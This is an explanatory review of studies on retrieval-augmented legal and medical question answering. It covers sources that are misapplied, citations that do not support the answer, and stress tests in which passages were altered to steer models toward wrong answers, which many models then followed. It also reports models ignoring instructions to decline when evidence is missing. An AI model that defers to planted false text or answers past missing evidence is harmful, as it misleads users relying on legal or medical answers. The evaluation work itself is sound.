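An answer can match its source and still misstate the law, because the source may not apply. *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from European fishing law. The question is which rules governed catches of saithe and herring on 30 December 1983, just after a new regulation had taken effect. The new regulation replaced the earlier rules for saithe but left herring under another regulation. An answer that applies the new regulation to both fish relies on a genuine text that was in force, but is wrong about herring.

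The ClaimRAG-LAW results give a rough upper limit on how common such errors are. For GPT-5 with BM25 on the GDPR, the reference answer supported 49.6% of claims, and another 47.5% matched a relevant passage but not the reference answer. Across all systems and both laws, this second share ranged from 18.6% to 48.5%. Some of these claims may misapply the passage, but many are probably true details that the short reference answer leaves out.

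The opposite problem is a correct answer with a citation that doesn't support it. A reader who relied on such a citation in court would have no authority for the point.

*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, *Journal of Empirical Legal Studies*, 2025) reports an early test of commercial legal research tools. According to Das and colleagues, the tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of questions, and their most common failure was citing genuine sources that didn't support the answer. An earlier study by Dahl and colleagues found rates of 58% to 82% for general-purpose models on legal questions. The two studies used different questions and systems, so comparing their rates can't show how much retrieval helped.

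### What happens when the passages are false?

Molfetta and colleagues also tested whether models keep a correct answer when the supplied text points to a wrong one. The legal test had 1,127 questions, written by a language model, about how one European law changes another, and the medical test was MedQA. Each model answered without any text, with sound text and with altered text. The sound text was the two laws concerned for the legal questions, and background material written by a language model for MedQA.

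A model changed details in the text so that it led toward a wrong answer without stating that answer. The prompt warned that the text might be incomplete or misleading. These are the accuracies in percent.

| Model | Law, no text | Law, sound | Law, altered | MedQA, no text | MedQA, sound | MedQA, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.7 | 68.0 | 31.8 | 62.6 | 63.7 | 11.9 |
| Qwen3 8B | 50.1 | 86.1 | 20.3 | 67.3 | 68.1 | 18.9 |
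| GPT-OSS 20B | 53.9 | 88.4 | 13.7 | 80.7 | 82.9 | 51.5 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 62.6 | 92.5 | 13.4 | 84.1 | 86.4 | 54.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.5 | 97.5 | 14.0 | 86.9 | 89.7 | 18.8 |

The scores give a minimum for how many correct answers each model abandoned. Gemini 2.5 Flash got 86.9% of MedQA questions right without text and 18.8% with altered text. Even if it had already known every answer it still got right, it must have abandoned

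(86.9 − 18.8) / 86.9 ≈ 78%

of its correct answers. The minimum for GPT-OSS 120B was 35% in medicine and 79% in law.

Text that is only partly false can also lower scores. When a fifth of the legal text was altered, GPT-OSS 20B scored 35.7%, 18 points below its score with no text.

These figures describe a worst case, since the alterations targeted each question. Ordinary search failures seem to do much less damage than text designed to mislead the model. *IRB* (Do, Taleka and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 1,000 questions generated from recent Wikipedia articles. When the search missed a document needed for a question that the model had answered correctly without retrieval, GPT-OSS 120B still answered correctly 90% of the time, and GPT-4.1 did so 69% of the time. These questions aren't legal or medical, however.

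Molfetta and colleagues conclude that models defer too much to apparent authority, especially in law, and that larger models do so more. Their experiment doesn't test authority directly, which would require presenting the same false statement, say, once as a court ruling and once as an anonymous comment. The difference between law and medicine also depends on the model. Four of the seven models scored lower with altered text in medicine than in law. Larger models did worse with altered text in law, but the two GPT-OSS models resisted it best in medicine.

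Following the retrieved text is sometimes correct, because the law may have changed since the model was trained. But a model can't reliably tell from the wording alone whether a regulation was officially amended or the document was altered. Controlling which documents enter the corpus and recording where they came from would give better protection.

### Does retrieved text stop models from declining?

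A system could avoid many errors by declining to answer when the search fails. The prompt in Do and colleagues' tests encouraged models to say when they didn't know the answer. The table shows what four of the models did when the search had missed at least one necessary document. The figures are percentages of questions.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.4 | 18.1 | 26.5 |
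| GPT-4.1 | 38.4 | 31.0 | 30.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 29.7 | 18.3 | 52.0 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 33.3 | 36.6 | 30.1 |

All eight models declined to answer far more often after a failed search than after a successful one. GPT-5, for example, declined only 1.8% of questions after a successful search. But after a failed search, the models still gave wrong answers to 15% to 37% of questions.

With more retrieved documents, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5 mini declined to answer less often and gave both more correct and more wrong answers. A longer list is more likely to include the right document, but it also seems to lead models to answer even when that document is missing.

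For questions with a false premise, the effect of retrieval depended on the model. GPT-5 rejected 24% of false premises without retrieval and 50.5% with it, whereas GPT-4.1 mini's rate fell from 10% to 1.5%. With retrieval, GPT-4.1 mini usually answered even the questions whose premises it had rejected without it, including when the search found the right documents. These results come from a single run, and two language models graded the answers.

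*Beyond Case Law* (Chae, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models decline to answer questions about Korean fire-safety law when they lack evidence. One decree defines a "windowless floor" partly by comparing the size of its openings with its floor area, but a separate decree on buildings explains how to measure floor area. The researchers generated 3,395 multiple-choice questions that each required two documents linked in this way. They then withheld the second document and added the option "cannot be determined", which the prompt told the models to choose if the evidence was insufficient.

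When a document was missing, GPT-4o still answered 28% of the questions, and four models with 8 to 32 billion parameters answered 46% to 57%. With both documents, all five models answered between 79% and 86% of the questions correctly. Further training on legal text made two Qwen3 models more accurate when they had both documents, but less likely to decline to answer when one was missing.

When the models failed to decline, some of the answers that counted as unsafe may have been correct ones from memory, since the models answered 56% to 67% of the questions correctly with no documents. Those correct answers wouldn't have misled a user, but they still broke the instruction to rely on the evidence. Chae and colleagues didn't offer the option to decline when they tested the models without documents, so the experiment can't show whether the first document made models more willing to answer.

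Even without retrieval, models tend to choose a wrong answer rather than reject all the available options. When Molfetta and colleagues replaced the correct option with a statement that none of the options was correct, Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy without retrieval fell from 87% to 52% on legal questions and from 92% to 63% on medical ones. Retrieval may make this tendency worse, but it isn't the only cause.

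### Would a second attempt give the same answer?

With retrieval, an answer can depend on where the software puts the retrieved passage in the prompt, which users normally can't see. Ozaki and colleagues moved the same relevant passage from before the question to after the answer options, and Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy on MedMCQA fell from 89.5% to 79.3%. When two irrelevant passages accompanied the relevant one, the same move lowered Meditron 70B's accuracy from 54.0% to 34.2%.

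Format affects closed-book answers too, but less in the available tests. When Molfetta and colleagues changed the option labels, removed them, or always put the correct option last, the average law and medicine scores of Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-OSS 120B changed by at most about six points.

Buskila's small models were very consistent across repeated runs, both with and without retrieved passages, but the scores of Shin's retrieval system for the Japanese bar exam varied considerably from run to run. Shin ran the closed-book model only once per exam, so it isn't clear how much of that variation came from the search and how much from the model.

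A model can get the same score on every run even if its answers change. Two runs that each score 75% could get completely different questions wrong, so that only half of the questions would be right both times. A useful test would be to run the model several times with retrieval and several times without it, then count how many questions get the same answer in every run under each condition.

### Can citations help a reader catch errors?

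A citation lets a reader check a claim against its source, so it should help most when the source doesn't support the claim. Specialists can catch such errors, as the examiners of the Polish appeal exam did when GPT-4.1 cited irrelevant decisions, but a client without legal training might not notice them.

Citations are less helpful when the source supports the claim but doesn't settle the question. Someone who opened the new fishing regulation would also have to notice that it left the herring rules in place. Checking the cited Korean decree on windowless floors would not show that the search had missed the rule for measuring floor area.

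Checking also takes time. In its 149 answers about the GDPR, GPT-5 with BM25 made about 2,670 claims, of which 51 were unsupported. A reader who spent one minute on each claim would find an unsupported one about every 52 minutes on average. Many readers would probably check only a few citations, and seeing citations might even make them less careful. Das and colleagues note that people tend to think legal AI systems are more reliable than they are.

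None of this measures whether citations help on balance. The Polish examiners saw only one version of each judgment, and Das and colleagues relied on software and a legal expert to check claims. A direct test would give lawyers or doctors the same answers with and without citations, then compare how many errors they caught, how many correct statements they rejected and how long they took.
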